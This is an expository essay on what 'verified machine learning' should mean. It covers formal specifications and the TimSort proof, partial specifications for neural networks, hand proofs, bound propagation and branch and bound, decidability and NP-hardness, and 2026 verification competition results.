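# What "verified machine learning" should mean: specifications and guarantees for learned models

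## What formal verification requires and what a learned model lacks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a precisely stated requirement. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) documents that chip designers and aircraft makers already rely on it. In machine learning, a developer collects examples instead of writing rules, then runs a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a general-purpose formula until its outputs fit those examples. "Verified machine learning" is the hope that a learned model can come with a proof about its behaviour, but researchers disagree on what that proof should establish.

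*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces proofs about programs to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. He proved a small lemma for each instruction and then combined the lemmas. Today a program does much of this work. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure as taking three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. ("Model" here means a mathematical description, whether or not any of it was learned.) The verifier, a program that looks for a proof, returns "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E. If the answer is no, it typically also returns a counterexample, a case in which Φ fails. In practice, verifiers can also return "unknown" when they run out of time or precision.

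### A full specification, and half of one

Sorting a list is about the smallest task that shows all three inputs. The program below is insertion sort, where `y :: rest` means a list with first element `y` and remainder `rest`.

```
insert x []          = [x]
insert x (y :: rest) = if y < x then y :: insert x rest
                       else x :: y :: rest

sort []          = []
sort (y :: rest) = insert y (sort rest)
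```

This text is S. The environment E is the caller, and we assume only that it supplies a finite list of natural numbers. Φ comes from *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook Software Foundations. It requires that, for every list $l$, the output $sort(l)$ is in increasing order and is a permutation of $l$, meaning that it contains the same items the same number of times.

The proof of the first part uses induction and the lemma that inserting an item into an ordered list leaves it ordered. `sort` starts with the empty list, which is ordered, and inserts items one at a time, so its result is ordered whatever the length of the input.

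Both parts of Φ matter. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) considers a specification that requires only increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets it, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The verifier cannot detect the problem because it has no access to the English request behind the formula. The paper's benchmark includes 182 small programs whose formal contracts do not match their English descriptions, and the verifier for the language Dafny accepts all of them. The programs were chosen for this reason, so the figure does not indicate how often people write bad specifications, but it does show that a successful proof is not evidence of a good specification.

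### Proofs, tests and counterexamples

A test runs a program on one input, so it can miss errors that occur on others. In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) tried to prove the correctness of the Java version of TimSort, the default sorting routine in Python, Java and Android. They could not, because the code had a bug that testing had missed.

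TimSort cuts its input into stretches that are already in order, keeps a list of their lengths, and merges neighbouring stretches as it goes. Its programmers reserved memory for the list on the assumption that each length exceeds the sum of the next two, which would keep the list short. But the code enforced this condition only near the end of the list. For example, if the lengths are 120, 80, 25, 20, 30, the routine merges 25 with 20 and gets 120, 80, 45, 30. Merging then stops because the last three lengths satisfy the condition, although 120 is less than 80 + 45. An input of 67,108,864 elements, built to exploit this, overflows the reserved memory and crashes the program. Java's maintainers had already reported fixing an earlier bug in the same place. De Gouw and de Boer estimate that the number of devices using TimSort is well into the billions.

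The team then repaired the routine and proved, in more than two million inference steps, that it always finishes and never raises an exception. They did not prove that its output is in order or that it is a permutation of the input. So "verified TimSort" would be misleading unless one adds which properties were proved. *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, by Beckert, Sanders and colleagues, later presented a complete verification of a different fast sorter. Java's maintainers, meanwhile, kept the old algorithm and enlarged the reserved memory. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, by Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), reported another error in that correction.

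Testing amounts to proof when there are few enough inputs to try them all, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out in disputing the slogan in its title. Learned models usually have too many possible inputs for this. Even 28-by-28 greyscale images with 256 brightness levels, which are tiny by current standards, allow $256^{784}$ possible inputs, a number with 1,889 digits.

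A verifier is sound if every "yes" it gives is true, and complete if it answers "yes" whenever the property holds. Usage varies, and *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reserves "complete" for verifiers that always reach either a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement on all formal methods. Completeness is less strictly required, because Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide whether every program is correct. Tool builders therefore accept human help, handle only some programs, or tolerate false alarms.

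A sound verifier is itself software and may have bugs. One remedy is a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Frade's *Verified Insertion Sort in Rocq* defines a sorting function that returns the sorted list with such a certificate, a proof that the list is sorted and is a permutation of the input. Anyone who uses the function can rely on the small checker, regardless of how the proof was produced. There is always a trusted base, the parts that must be correct although nobody has proved them so, such as the checker itself and the hardware it runs on.

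### What training produces

A training procedure, or learner, takes labelled examples $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$ and returns a learned model $f$ whose parameters keep some measure of error on those examples small. In a feed-forward neural network, $f$ is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector, and applies a fixed function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

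Once training stops, $f$ is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so it is less mysterious as an object of proof than its reputation suggests. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The first has weights of 0, 1 and −1 and computes the larger of its two inputs exactly. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and one cannot tell what it is for by inspecting them. It returns 3.049 on (3, 2) and 9.026 on (4, 9), so one might guess that it approximates the maximum too.

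Suppose that is what its designer wanted, and let Φ be "the output is within 0.1 of the larger input". Both of those tests pass. If the inputs may be anything from 0 to 10, though, Φ is false, and (10, 0) is a counterexample: the network returns 10.853. If the inputs run from 1 to 10, Φ is true, and the proof takes a few lines. In that square the first two neurons always receive positive values, and the third does so exactly when $x_1 > x_2$. The network is therefore linear on each side of the diagonal, and its output minus the larger input equals

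$$0.07 - 0.0048\,x_1 - 0.0028\,x_2 \quad \text{if } x_2 \ge x_1,$$

$$0.07 - 0.0057\,x_1 - 0.0019\,x_2 \quad \text{if } x_1 \ge x_2.$$

Each expression is largest at (1, 1), where it is 0.0624, and smallest at (10, 10), where it is −0.006. No input in the square breaks the requirement.

So a learned model does supply an S. What it usually lacks is a Φ. The calculation above had one only because "the larger of two numbers" is a formula, and nobody has a formula for "this photograph shows a cat". Developers have the labelled examples instead, and in practice these serve as the specification. That is a much weaker thing than a specification in the verifier's sense. The examples amount to $n$ separate equations, $f(x_i) = y_i$. A formal specification has the form

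$$\forall x \in X:\ \Phi(x, f(x)),$$

where $X$ is the whole set of admissible inputs. Infinitely many functions satisfy the same $n$ equations and disagree everywhere else. Training does not even enforce the equations, since it will accept an error on one example for a better fit on the others.

*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) describes a case in which the data conflict with a set of written rules. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, with four measurements for each: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face (such as a river bank), slope, and peak shaking. A model made of 100 decision trees classified 82.5% of the held-out sites correctly. Kumar then expressed four rules from geotechnical knowledge as formulas and used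 a solver to search for violations. One rule forbids predicting spreading where groundwater is more than 5 metres deep. Another requires that stronger shaking never lower the predicted risk.

The solver found violations of all four. With groundwater at 5.001 metres, the model still predicted a 52% probability of spreading. For another site, raising the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the predicted probability of spreading.

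The examples could hardly have ruled this out everywhere, because very few of them fall in some of the regions the rules cover. A third rule covers sites with weak shaking more than 2.5 kilometres from a free face, and only 4 of the recorded sites meet those conditions. The fourth rule also requires flat ground, and only 1 of the 4 sites has it. None of the 4 had spread, but the model still predicted spreading in both regions.

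The model that came closest to compliance met three of the four rules, with an accuracy of 67.2%, and none of Kumar's 33 variants combined full compliance with accuracy above 80%. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect real patterns at Christchurch that the rules exclude, so these results don't show that the rules are right and the data wrong. Kumar describes the thresholds as engineering bounds for that site, not as physical laws. A model that met all four rules could still give wrong answers, because the rules are a partial specification that excludes some wrong answers without giving the right one for every site. The proofs also have an E, a box of permitted measurements that contains all but two of the recorded sites, and Kumar claims nothing about inputs outside it.

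### The wording of the goal

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry first published their account of "verified AI" in July 2016, as a white paper for a workshop on AI safety and control. In the abstract of the October 2017 version, they define the goal as systems that are "provably correct with respect to mathematically-specified requirements", but in the introduction they define it as systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" with respect to such requirements. They kept the weaker definition when they revised the text in 2022. Under that definition, "verified" need not imply a proof. Seshia and colleagues count some simulation methods as formal verification, including best-effort searches for violations that prove nothing if they find none.

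Both wordings assume that the requirements have already been specified mathematically, though the authors recognize that this is a large assumption and list specification among their five challenges. They also expect problems with the other two inputs, E and S. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to name all the variables that E should contain, and S is not fixed if the system keeps learning after its release.

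*A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, by Crook, Morgan and colleagues, circulated in 2021 and appeared in 2022. It reports a strong consensus that combining machine learning with the assurance of verification is desirable, but adds that "it is unclear what such 'verified ML' should look like". It notes that many applications have no specification that relates inputs to correct outputs, and so asks which other properties one could check at all, for any kind of model.

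Other researchers have made other choices, often under the same word. Four questions separate them.

1. What object does the guarantee describe? It could be one trained model, the learner that produced it, a single output, or the whole machine of which the model is a part. Even "one trained model" is ambiguous between a function on exact real numbers and the program that computes it on a chip, with rounding.
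2. Against which property? Absence of crashes and correct sorting are both properties of a sorting routine, and the proof for TimSort covers only absence of crashes.
3. Over which inputs? Bollig's second network meets its requirement on one square and fails on a slightly larger one. Other options are every possible input, the neighbourhood of a single photograph, or whatever inputs a given probability distribution produces.
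4. With what kind of certainty? A deductive proof allows no exceptions as long as the trusted base is sound. A statistical guarantee allows a stated rate of error, and usually also a small probability that the stated rate is itself too low.

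## The argument that a learned model cannot be verified

One objection is that the second of these questions, which property to prove, has no suitable answer for the tasks that people give to machine learning. The argument for this has two premises.

1. To verify a system is to prove that it conforms to a specification.
2. People use machine learning for tasks whose specification nobody can write, such as deciding whether a picture shows a cat.
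3. So a learned model has nothing to be verified against.

Leucker, in *Formal verification of neural networks*, argues that machine learning is popular because formal specifications are missing, and that their absence makes traditional verification inappropriate. Bollig says that writing down when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat would be extremely hard, and that "if we could, we probably would not need a neural network anymore". This is a reason to expect specifications to remain missing. On this view, the developers did not carelessly omit a specification, since they would have written an ordinary program if they had one.

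The conclusion does not follow, although a weaker one does: no proof available today can establish that a cat classifier is right about cats.

### What a proof can show about a running program

Computer scientists debated the first premise in the 1970s, in relation to ordinary software. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was bound to fail, mainly for a sociological reason. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it, use it and generalize it. The formal verification of a program consists of thousands of routine steps that nobody will read, so people cannot come to believe it in this way.

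They also objected on logical grounds that no proof covers the step from people's informal idea of what they want to a formal program. If the verifier prints "VERIFIED", they wrote, the programmer knows that the program is formally correct, but not how reliable or safe it is, or what happens when it exceeds its working limits.

The complaint that useful software may lack a specification is older than its application to learned models. De Millo and colleagues gave the example of SYNCHEM, a program for finding ways to synthesize organic chemicals. It works if it synthesizes the chemical, and they could not see how to turn that standard into something a verifier could use. They also mentioned numerical routines that engineers rely on to build aircraft and that work "for no reason that anyone knows".

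The sociological argument has held up poorly. Hardly anyone will ever read the TimSort proof, but the attempt to construct it exposed a real bug. The logical objection has held up better, and W. D. Maurer, a defender of verification, conceded it within months. In Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), he separated program correctness (whether the program satisfies its specification) from specification correctness (whether the specification is what the users wanted). A proof can settle only program correctness, because "we have no way of proving what users want". Maurer expected verified programs to go wrong by following their instructions too literally, for instance by sending out a check for $0.00 because no instruction ruled it out.

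Another correspondent, Joshua Turner, thought the difficulty fatal because a machine-readable specification is itself a kind of program, so a verifier can show only that two encodings agree. Leslie Lamport disagreed with the critics altogether, arguing that a program is a mathematical object and that an unverified one has the status of a conjecture. In a later comment on that *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport credited De Millo, Lipton and Perlis with excellent observations but complained that they had contrasted sensible engineering with a view of verification held only by its most naive proponents, though Lamport admitted there were quite a few of them.

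*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) locates the problem in what the world contains rather than in what users want. On October 5, 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The people assessing the threat judged an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

Smith distinguishes between a program, the model of the world its designers based it on, and the world itself. A correctness proof relates the program to the model. No comparable theory describes how the model relates to the world, and every model must omit something to be usable. Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but a proof would not have prevented the false alarm, because the system's designers had not thought of the moon.

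Fetzer (1988) made the most sweeping claim. He argued in *Program Verification* that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". In his view, people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program is a causal model of that structure, and no deduction can guarantee what it will do.

"Editorial Process Verification", by ten researchers in the March 1989 *Communications of the ACM*, replied that their field had never promised an absolute guarantee about execution on hardware, and that Fetzer was attacking a parody of it. Fetzer answered that absolute verification, which is conclusive, cannot apply to physical systems, and that the relative verification that can apply to them is not conclusive.

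By then the two sides disagreed less about what a proof shows than about who had claimed otherwise. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is close to Smith's position. Paulson (2025) observes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that programmers routinely make assumptions everyone knows to be false, such as that the compiler and hardware are faultless. Each assumption needs some kind of attention, but not necessarily a proof.

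A conditional form of the first premise therefore remains true. If the machine executes the program as the proof assumes, and if E describes the surroundings, then Φ holds. (Rounding makes the first condition hard to meet for learned models.) People must still judge whether Φ is what they wanted. All of this applies to both insertion sort and neural networks, but the judgement is much easier for insertion sort. Anyone can read "in increasing order, and a permutation of the input" and agree that it means sorting, but there is no such formula for the cat.

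### Tasks with a specification and tasks without one

The second premise is implausible because people do train models for tasks they can specify. They do so because being able to recognize a right answer doesn't mean being able to produce one efficiently. A specification is *full* if it determines, for every admissible input, which outputs are acceptable.

A database index records where each key sits in a sorted file. A learned index is a model that predicts the position from the key, compressing a table the database already has. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that includes two such networks. Its specification pairs input intervals with output intervals and requires that, for any key in an input interval, the prediction lie in the matching output interval. Suppose keys 10, 14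 and 31 sit at positions 1, 2 and 3, and the permitted error is half a position. For key 14, the network must return a number between 1.5 and 2.5. The table supplies a full specification, up to the permitted error, so the premise is false here.

Learned indexes normally use several networks arranged in a tree, with a switch that selects one of them. Verification tools handle the switch badly or not at all, so the benchmark uses a single larger network instead. Any proof therefore applies to that network rather than to the original design.

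Electricity grids provide a case in which nobody has a table but anyone can check an answer. An operator must decide how much each generator should supply in order to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading the grid. Engineers call this problem AC optimal power flow. In the competition's ml4acopf benchmark, a network takes the demand across the grid and predicts a solution, and the specification tests the prediction in four ways:

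- the power at each junction of the grid balances;
- the flow on each line stays within its limits;
- each generator stays within its range;
- each voltage stays within its range.

Networks have trouble meeting some of these constraints, so the benchmark requires only that the worst violation stay within a tolerance. The standard file format for specifications does not support the sines and cosines in the equations. The benchmark therefore adds a second component to the network to compute the size of each violation, and the verifier has to show that this size stays within the tolerance. An error in that component would be an error in the specification, so the component belongs to the trusted base.

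Two further details limit what a "yes" means. First, the designers adjusted the tolerance and the range of inputs according to whether a simple search could easily find a counterexample. This makes the benchmark suitably hard, but it does not show how large a violation the grid can bear. Second, all four tests check whether a plan is feasible and none checks its cost, so a wasteful plan can pass. The missing requirement that no feasible plan is cheaper is easy to state, so a full specification exists, but checking it means comparing the prediction with every feasible alternative.

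In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) used the physical equations as the reference for a related task, bounding the worst prediction error of networks for grids with 14 to 200 junctions. Calculating that error exactly is intractable, so they solved a looser version of the problem and tightened it step by step.

What developers can prove also depends on how they divide the work between the network and a conventional solver. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) considers networks that predict only the generator settings and leave the rest to the solver. When the solver converges, power balances exactly. But the solver works by repeated approximation, and the usual verification methods don't work on it because they carry bounds through a fixed sequence of operations. A network that predicts the whole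 state of the grid is easier to verify, but its predictions may violate the constraints.

The cat classifier has neither a table nor equations to specify it, because no table covers photographs that nobody has taken yet and no equation tests whether a photograph shows a cat. "Most people shown this picture would call it a cat" is a fair account of what we want, but a verifier cannot evaluate it. A second, more accurate network could stand in for the people, but then Turner's complaint would apply, because the proof would show only that two networks agree. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, call a formal specification for tasks that mimic human perception "very hard, if not impossible" to write. The premise is true of such tasks but not of learned models in general.

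### What partial specifications can do

Even for the cat, the argument needs one more step. The first premise is that verification requires a specification of some kind, but the second establishes only that nobody has a full one. A verifier can still prove that a model meets a partial specification, just as the TimSort team proved only the absence of exceptions.

Leucker comes close to this position and calls for formalizing requirements that have so far been informal. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) concludes that someone has to specify properties whether the programming starts from an algorithm or from data.

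Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. The company offers no formula for the right answer, but it wrote three kinds of property, which Ladner and colleagues list. Robustness properties concern the effect of altering 2 to 16 readings by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity properties concern shifts of 5% to 20% in a given direction. "If-then" properties require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the readings fall in certain ranges.

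In 2018, Seshia and colleagues tried to survey the properties that people could specify for deep networks. They describe eleven overlapping groups, including robustness, fairness, assumptions about the distribution of inputs, test coverage and requirements on the training algorithm. One group avoids the cat problem by specifying the whole system instead of the network. For an automatic braking system they write

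$$\mathbf{G}\,[\text{AV moving} \Rightarrow dist(x_{AV}, x_{env}) > \Delta],$$

which means that at all times, if the vehicle is moving, its distance from surrounding objects exceeds $\Delta$. Nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. But the formula does not yield a specification for the network inside the car. What they could derive from it was guidance on where to search for counterexamples.

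They also divide properties by how one detects a violation. One input and its output are enough to show that a model violates a trace property, while detecting a violation of a hyperproperty requires comparing two or more runs. Monotonicity is a hyperproperty, since a loan decision can violate it only in comparison with another decision. This division matters for the no-specification argument because many of the hyperproperties compare a model's outputs only with each other. People can therefore state them without knowing any right answers, but a useless model can also satisfy them.

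Consider a constant model, which returns the same output $c$ for every input. The table tests it against definitions adapted from the survey.

| Property | What it requires | Does the constant model satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Global robustness | Inputs close to each other get similar outputs | Yes |
| Semantic invariance | Inputs in the same class, such as one scene with the car shifted, get the same output | Yes |
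| Monotonicity | If $x_1 \preceq x_2$, then $f(x_1) \preceq f(x_2)$ | Yes |
| Demographic parity | The probability of each output does not depend on a sensitive attribute | Yes |
| Local robustness at an example $x$ with correct label $y$ | Every input close to $x$ gets the output $y$ | Only if $y = c$ |
| Input-output relation | If $P(x)$ holds, then $Q(x, f(x))$ holds | Only if $Q(x, c)$ holds whenever $P(x)$ does |

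A useless model can satisfy a specification. A classifier that labels every picture a cat is perfectly robust, and a lender that refuses everyone is monotone in income and treats all groups alike. Rules written by experts can have the same weakness, since a model that predicts "no spreading" at every site satisfies all four of Kumar's rules for Christchurch. In the extreme case, any program provably meets a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", as Ladkin (2019) points out in *Fetzer*. Ladkin offers this to refute the claim that program verification is impossible. The argument is logically valid, but it also shows that a successful verification can mean very little.

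Partial specifications are still useful. The TimSort proof was worth having, even though a program that does nothing would satisfy the same property. Developers can also report accuracy on held-out examples alongside a proof, and a constant model will score badly unless nearly all the examples have the same label.

They can also write specifications that no constant model satisfies. A model that always returns $c$ meets $\forall x \in X:\ \Phi(x, f(x))$ exactly when $c$ is an acceptable output for every $x$ in $X$, so a specification excludes all constant models if no single output is acceptable for every input. Suppose one if-then property requires an estimate above 1,000 hours when the readings are those of a new bearing, and another requires an estimate below 100 hours when they are those of a badly worn one. No constant model meets both, but a model that returns 2,000 for the new bearing's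 readings and 50 for everything else does, so further properties are needed to exclude it.

For the cat classifier, local robustness rules out constant classifiers if the labelled examples include at least one cat and one dog. But it relies on the labels again, and it allows any output for pictures that are not close to a labelled one.

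## Properties that must hold for every input in a region

Most of the partial specifications above have the same shape. They name a condition $P$ on the input and a condition $Q$ on the output, and require that

$$\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

The inputs that satisfy $P$ form a region, and the property must hold at every point in it. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input number. $Q$ is usually a few linear inequalities, such as "the third output is smaller than the others". A verifier looks for an input that satisfies $P$ but whose output violates $Q$. Finding one disproves the property, and showing that none exists proves it.

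If no input satisfies $P$, the implication is true for every model $f$. This happens, for example, when a typo puts a lower limit above the matching upper limit.

### Rules for one run, two runs and two networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its neural-network version takes five numbers that describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder, scores five possible pieces of advice, and gives the one with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks to test Reluplex, an early neural-network verifier. One property requires that "clear of conflict", the advice that no turn is needed, never has the lowest score in the region of inputs where the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

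The rule is worth proving because a violation would mean advice to keep flying towards an oncoming aircraft. But it is weak, because any turn satisfies it, including a turn into the intruder's path.

Ladner and colleagues report that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. Their 2026 competition used 186 of them (four properties on all 45 networks, and six on one network each) with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, proved each of the first 46 in under three seconds.

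A monotonicity property compares a network's outputs on two inputs. Some networks in the competition estimate how many records a database query will return. Widening a query cannot reduce the number of matching records, so the estimate should not fall. The competition also included 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. Ladner and colleagues do not yet describe these properties, so it is hard to judge how much the failures matter.

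Fairness can take a similar form. Bollig considers a network that decides on loans, and requires that two applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the same decision:

$$\forall x, x' \in R:\ \big(x_i = x'_i \text{ for all } i \in K\big) \Rightarrow \operatorname{argmax} f(x) = \operatorname{argmax} f(x').$$

Here $R$ is the set of applicants under consideration, $K$ lists the features that are not sensitive, and argmax picks the decision with the highest score. A lender can satisfy this property by deleting gender from the inputs. If the remaining features include occupation or first name, the model may still treat men and women very differently, so a correct proof of the property would not establish what most people mean by fairness.

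Other properties compare two networks. Bollig's example is a company that wants to replace a large network with a small one and needs to know that both assign the same class to every input in $R$. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) specifies a numerical version, in which the first outputs of two networks must differ by at most 0.125 whenever their five inputs are all between 0 and 1. This fully specifies that output, since the old network determines which answers are acceptable, but the new network may also repeat the old one's mistakes.

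Until recently, the competition's file format allowed only one network and one input per property. One workaround is to combine two copies of the network side by side into one larger network, with a final layer that subtracts one output from the other. The CAISAR platform automates this kind of rewriting, but the verifier then has to analyze a network twice as large.

In Kumar's earthquake study, a model of 100 trees was trained to satisfy the rule about stronger shaking, and proving that it did by comparing two copies of the model took 480 seconds. Checking that each tree was monotone took only 0.6 seconds in total. This is enough to prove the rule because the model's score is the sum of the trees' scores, and a sum of monotone trees is also monotone. The faster check can fail on a model that satisfies the rule, since a sum may be monotone even when some of its parts are not, but any model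 that passes does satisfy it.

### A proof by hand

The first of Bollig's two small networks computes the larger of two numbers as

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

The last two terms sum to $x_2$, whatever its sign, and the first adds the amount, if any, by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$. Suppose $x_1$ lies in $[0, 2]$, $x_2$ in $[1, 3]$, and the property is that the output is at most 3.5. We can see that this is true because neither input exceeds 3, but a verifier has only the weights to work from.

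The simplest method computes a range for each part of the network in turn:

- $x_1 - x_2$ lies in $[-3, 1]$, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ lies in $[0, 1]$.
- $x_2$ lies in $[1, 3]$, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ does too.
- $-x_2$ lies in $[-3, -1]$, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ is 0.
- The output therefore lies in $[1, 4]$.

Since 4 is more than 3.5, the answer at this stage is "unknown". No input produces 4, because the first term reaches 1 only if $x_2 = 1$ and the second reaches 3 only if $x_2 = 3$. The method bounds each term separately, so it doesn't account for both terms containing the same $x_2$.

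The remedy is to consider two cases.

**If $x_1 \le x_2$**, the first term is 0 and the output is $x_2$, which is at most 3.

**If $x_1 \ge x_2$**, then $x_2 \le x_1 \le 2$ and $x_1 \ge x_2 \ge 1$. Both inputs therefore lie in $[1, 2]$, so the first term is at most 1, the second is at most 2, and the output is at most 3.

Every input falls under one of the cases, so the property holds. Narrowing the ranges in the second case was necessary because the old range for $x_2$ would have given $1 + 3 = 4$ again. The new bound is still loose, since the output there never exceeds 2, but the proof only requires a bound of at most 3.5.

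### Bound propagation, and branch and bound

Computing ranges layer by layer is called bound propagation. With plain intervals the slack tends to grow at every layer, so the result for a deep network is often useless. The better tools carry linear expressions in the inputs instead of bare numbers. If $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, then the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line between its two end points:

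$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the example, $z = x_1 - x_2$ with $l = -3$ and $u = 1$, so the first term is at most $(x_1 - x_2 + 3)/4$. Adding $x_2$ gives

$$f(x_1, x_2) \le \frac{x_1 + 3x_2 + 3}{4} \le \frac{2 + 9 + 3}{4} = 3.5.$$

The two occurrences of $x_2$ partly cancel, so the property follows without splitting into cases, but with no margin. Proving that the output is at most 3.2 would still require the split. CROWN, a widely used method, propagates linear bounds like this one. Its successor, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the final bound as tight as possible.

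Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region. If these don't prove the property, it splits the region in two and does the same for each part, splitting again where necessary. It stops when it has proved the property on every part, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out. It can split on the range of an input or, as above, on the sign of the number that enters a ReLU.

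Many neurons need no split because their sign is the same throughout the region. These neurons are called stable, and two of the three in the example are. With $n$ unstable neurons there may be $2^n$ cases, which is more than a million for $n = 20$. Good bounds can show that more neurons are stable and rule out many cases at once.

The difficulty of proving a property therefore depends on how a network computes its function as well as on which function it computes. One benchmark in the competition, ReluSplitter, contains networks that its designers rewrote to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same outputs, so the same properties hold but are harder to prove.

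### Why the problem is decidable, and why it is hard

A feed-forward ReLU network has no loops, and fixing the sign of each neuron's input makes the whole network linear. There are finitely many combinations of signs, so a verifier could in principle check them all. Rice's theorem, which rules out a general verifier for arbitrary programs, therefore does not apply to these networks.

Bollig gives a more general argument by translating networks into linear real arithmetic. This is a logical language whose variables stand for real numbers. Its formulas may add variables, multiply them by fixed numbers, compare the results, and use "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A neuron $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ becomes

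$$(z \le 0 \wedge y = 0) \ \vee\ (z > 0 \wedge y = z),$$

and a network becomes a conjunction of such formulas, whose length grows only moderately with the number of weights. The properties described above for maximum, fairness and agreement between two networks all fit into the same language.

An algorithm can decide whether any given sentence of linear real arithmetic is true. Bollig's version writes real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the strings that encode solutions to the formula. Checking the property then means checking whether the automaton accepts any string, which is easy.

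Sigmoid and tanh, two other common activation functions, contain exponentials, which the language lacks. If networks may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a certain logarithmic function, deciding their properties is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, which Bollig lists as open. Tools can still prove many properties of such networks by enclosing the curves between straight lines, but they are not guaranteed to always reach an answer.

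Even for ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Once someone supplies the right sign for every neuron, linear programming quickly finds the rest, but no known algorithm finds the signs quickly for every network. The proof of hardness turns logic puzzles into networks. Take the clause "A or B or C", and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

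$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$$

is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. Adding up one such expression per clause gives a network whose output can equal the number of clauses exactly when some assignment satisfies them all. Since the inputs are real numbers, the construction also needs a way to exclude values such as 0.4. The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - r) - 0.5$ does this, because it is zero only at $r = 0$ and $r = 1$.

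So a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. This is a worst-case result, so particular puzzles may still be easy. The competition includes 100 networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved all of them.

### What the tools achieved in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, whose main track had 3,373 instances (an instance is one network with one property and a time limit). The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also won the year before. In 2026 it solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 (59% of all instances) and finding a counterexample in the other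 1,182.

Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 instances. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organizers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck and one for α,β-CROWN.

Splitting into cases accounts for much of this success. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. The comparison somewhat understates what simple bounds can do, because the designers of several benchmarks had discarded properties that such bounds could prove.

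The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Power grids (ml4acopf) | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
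| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

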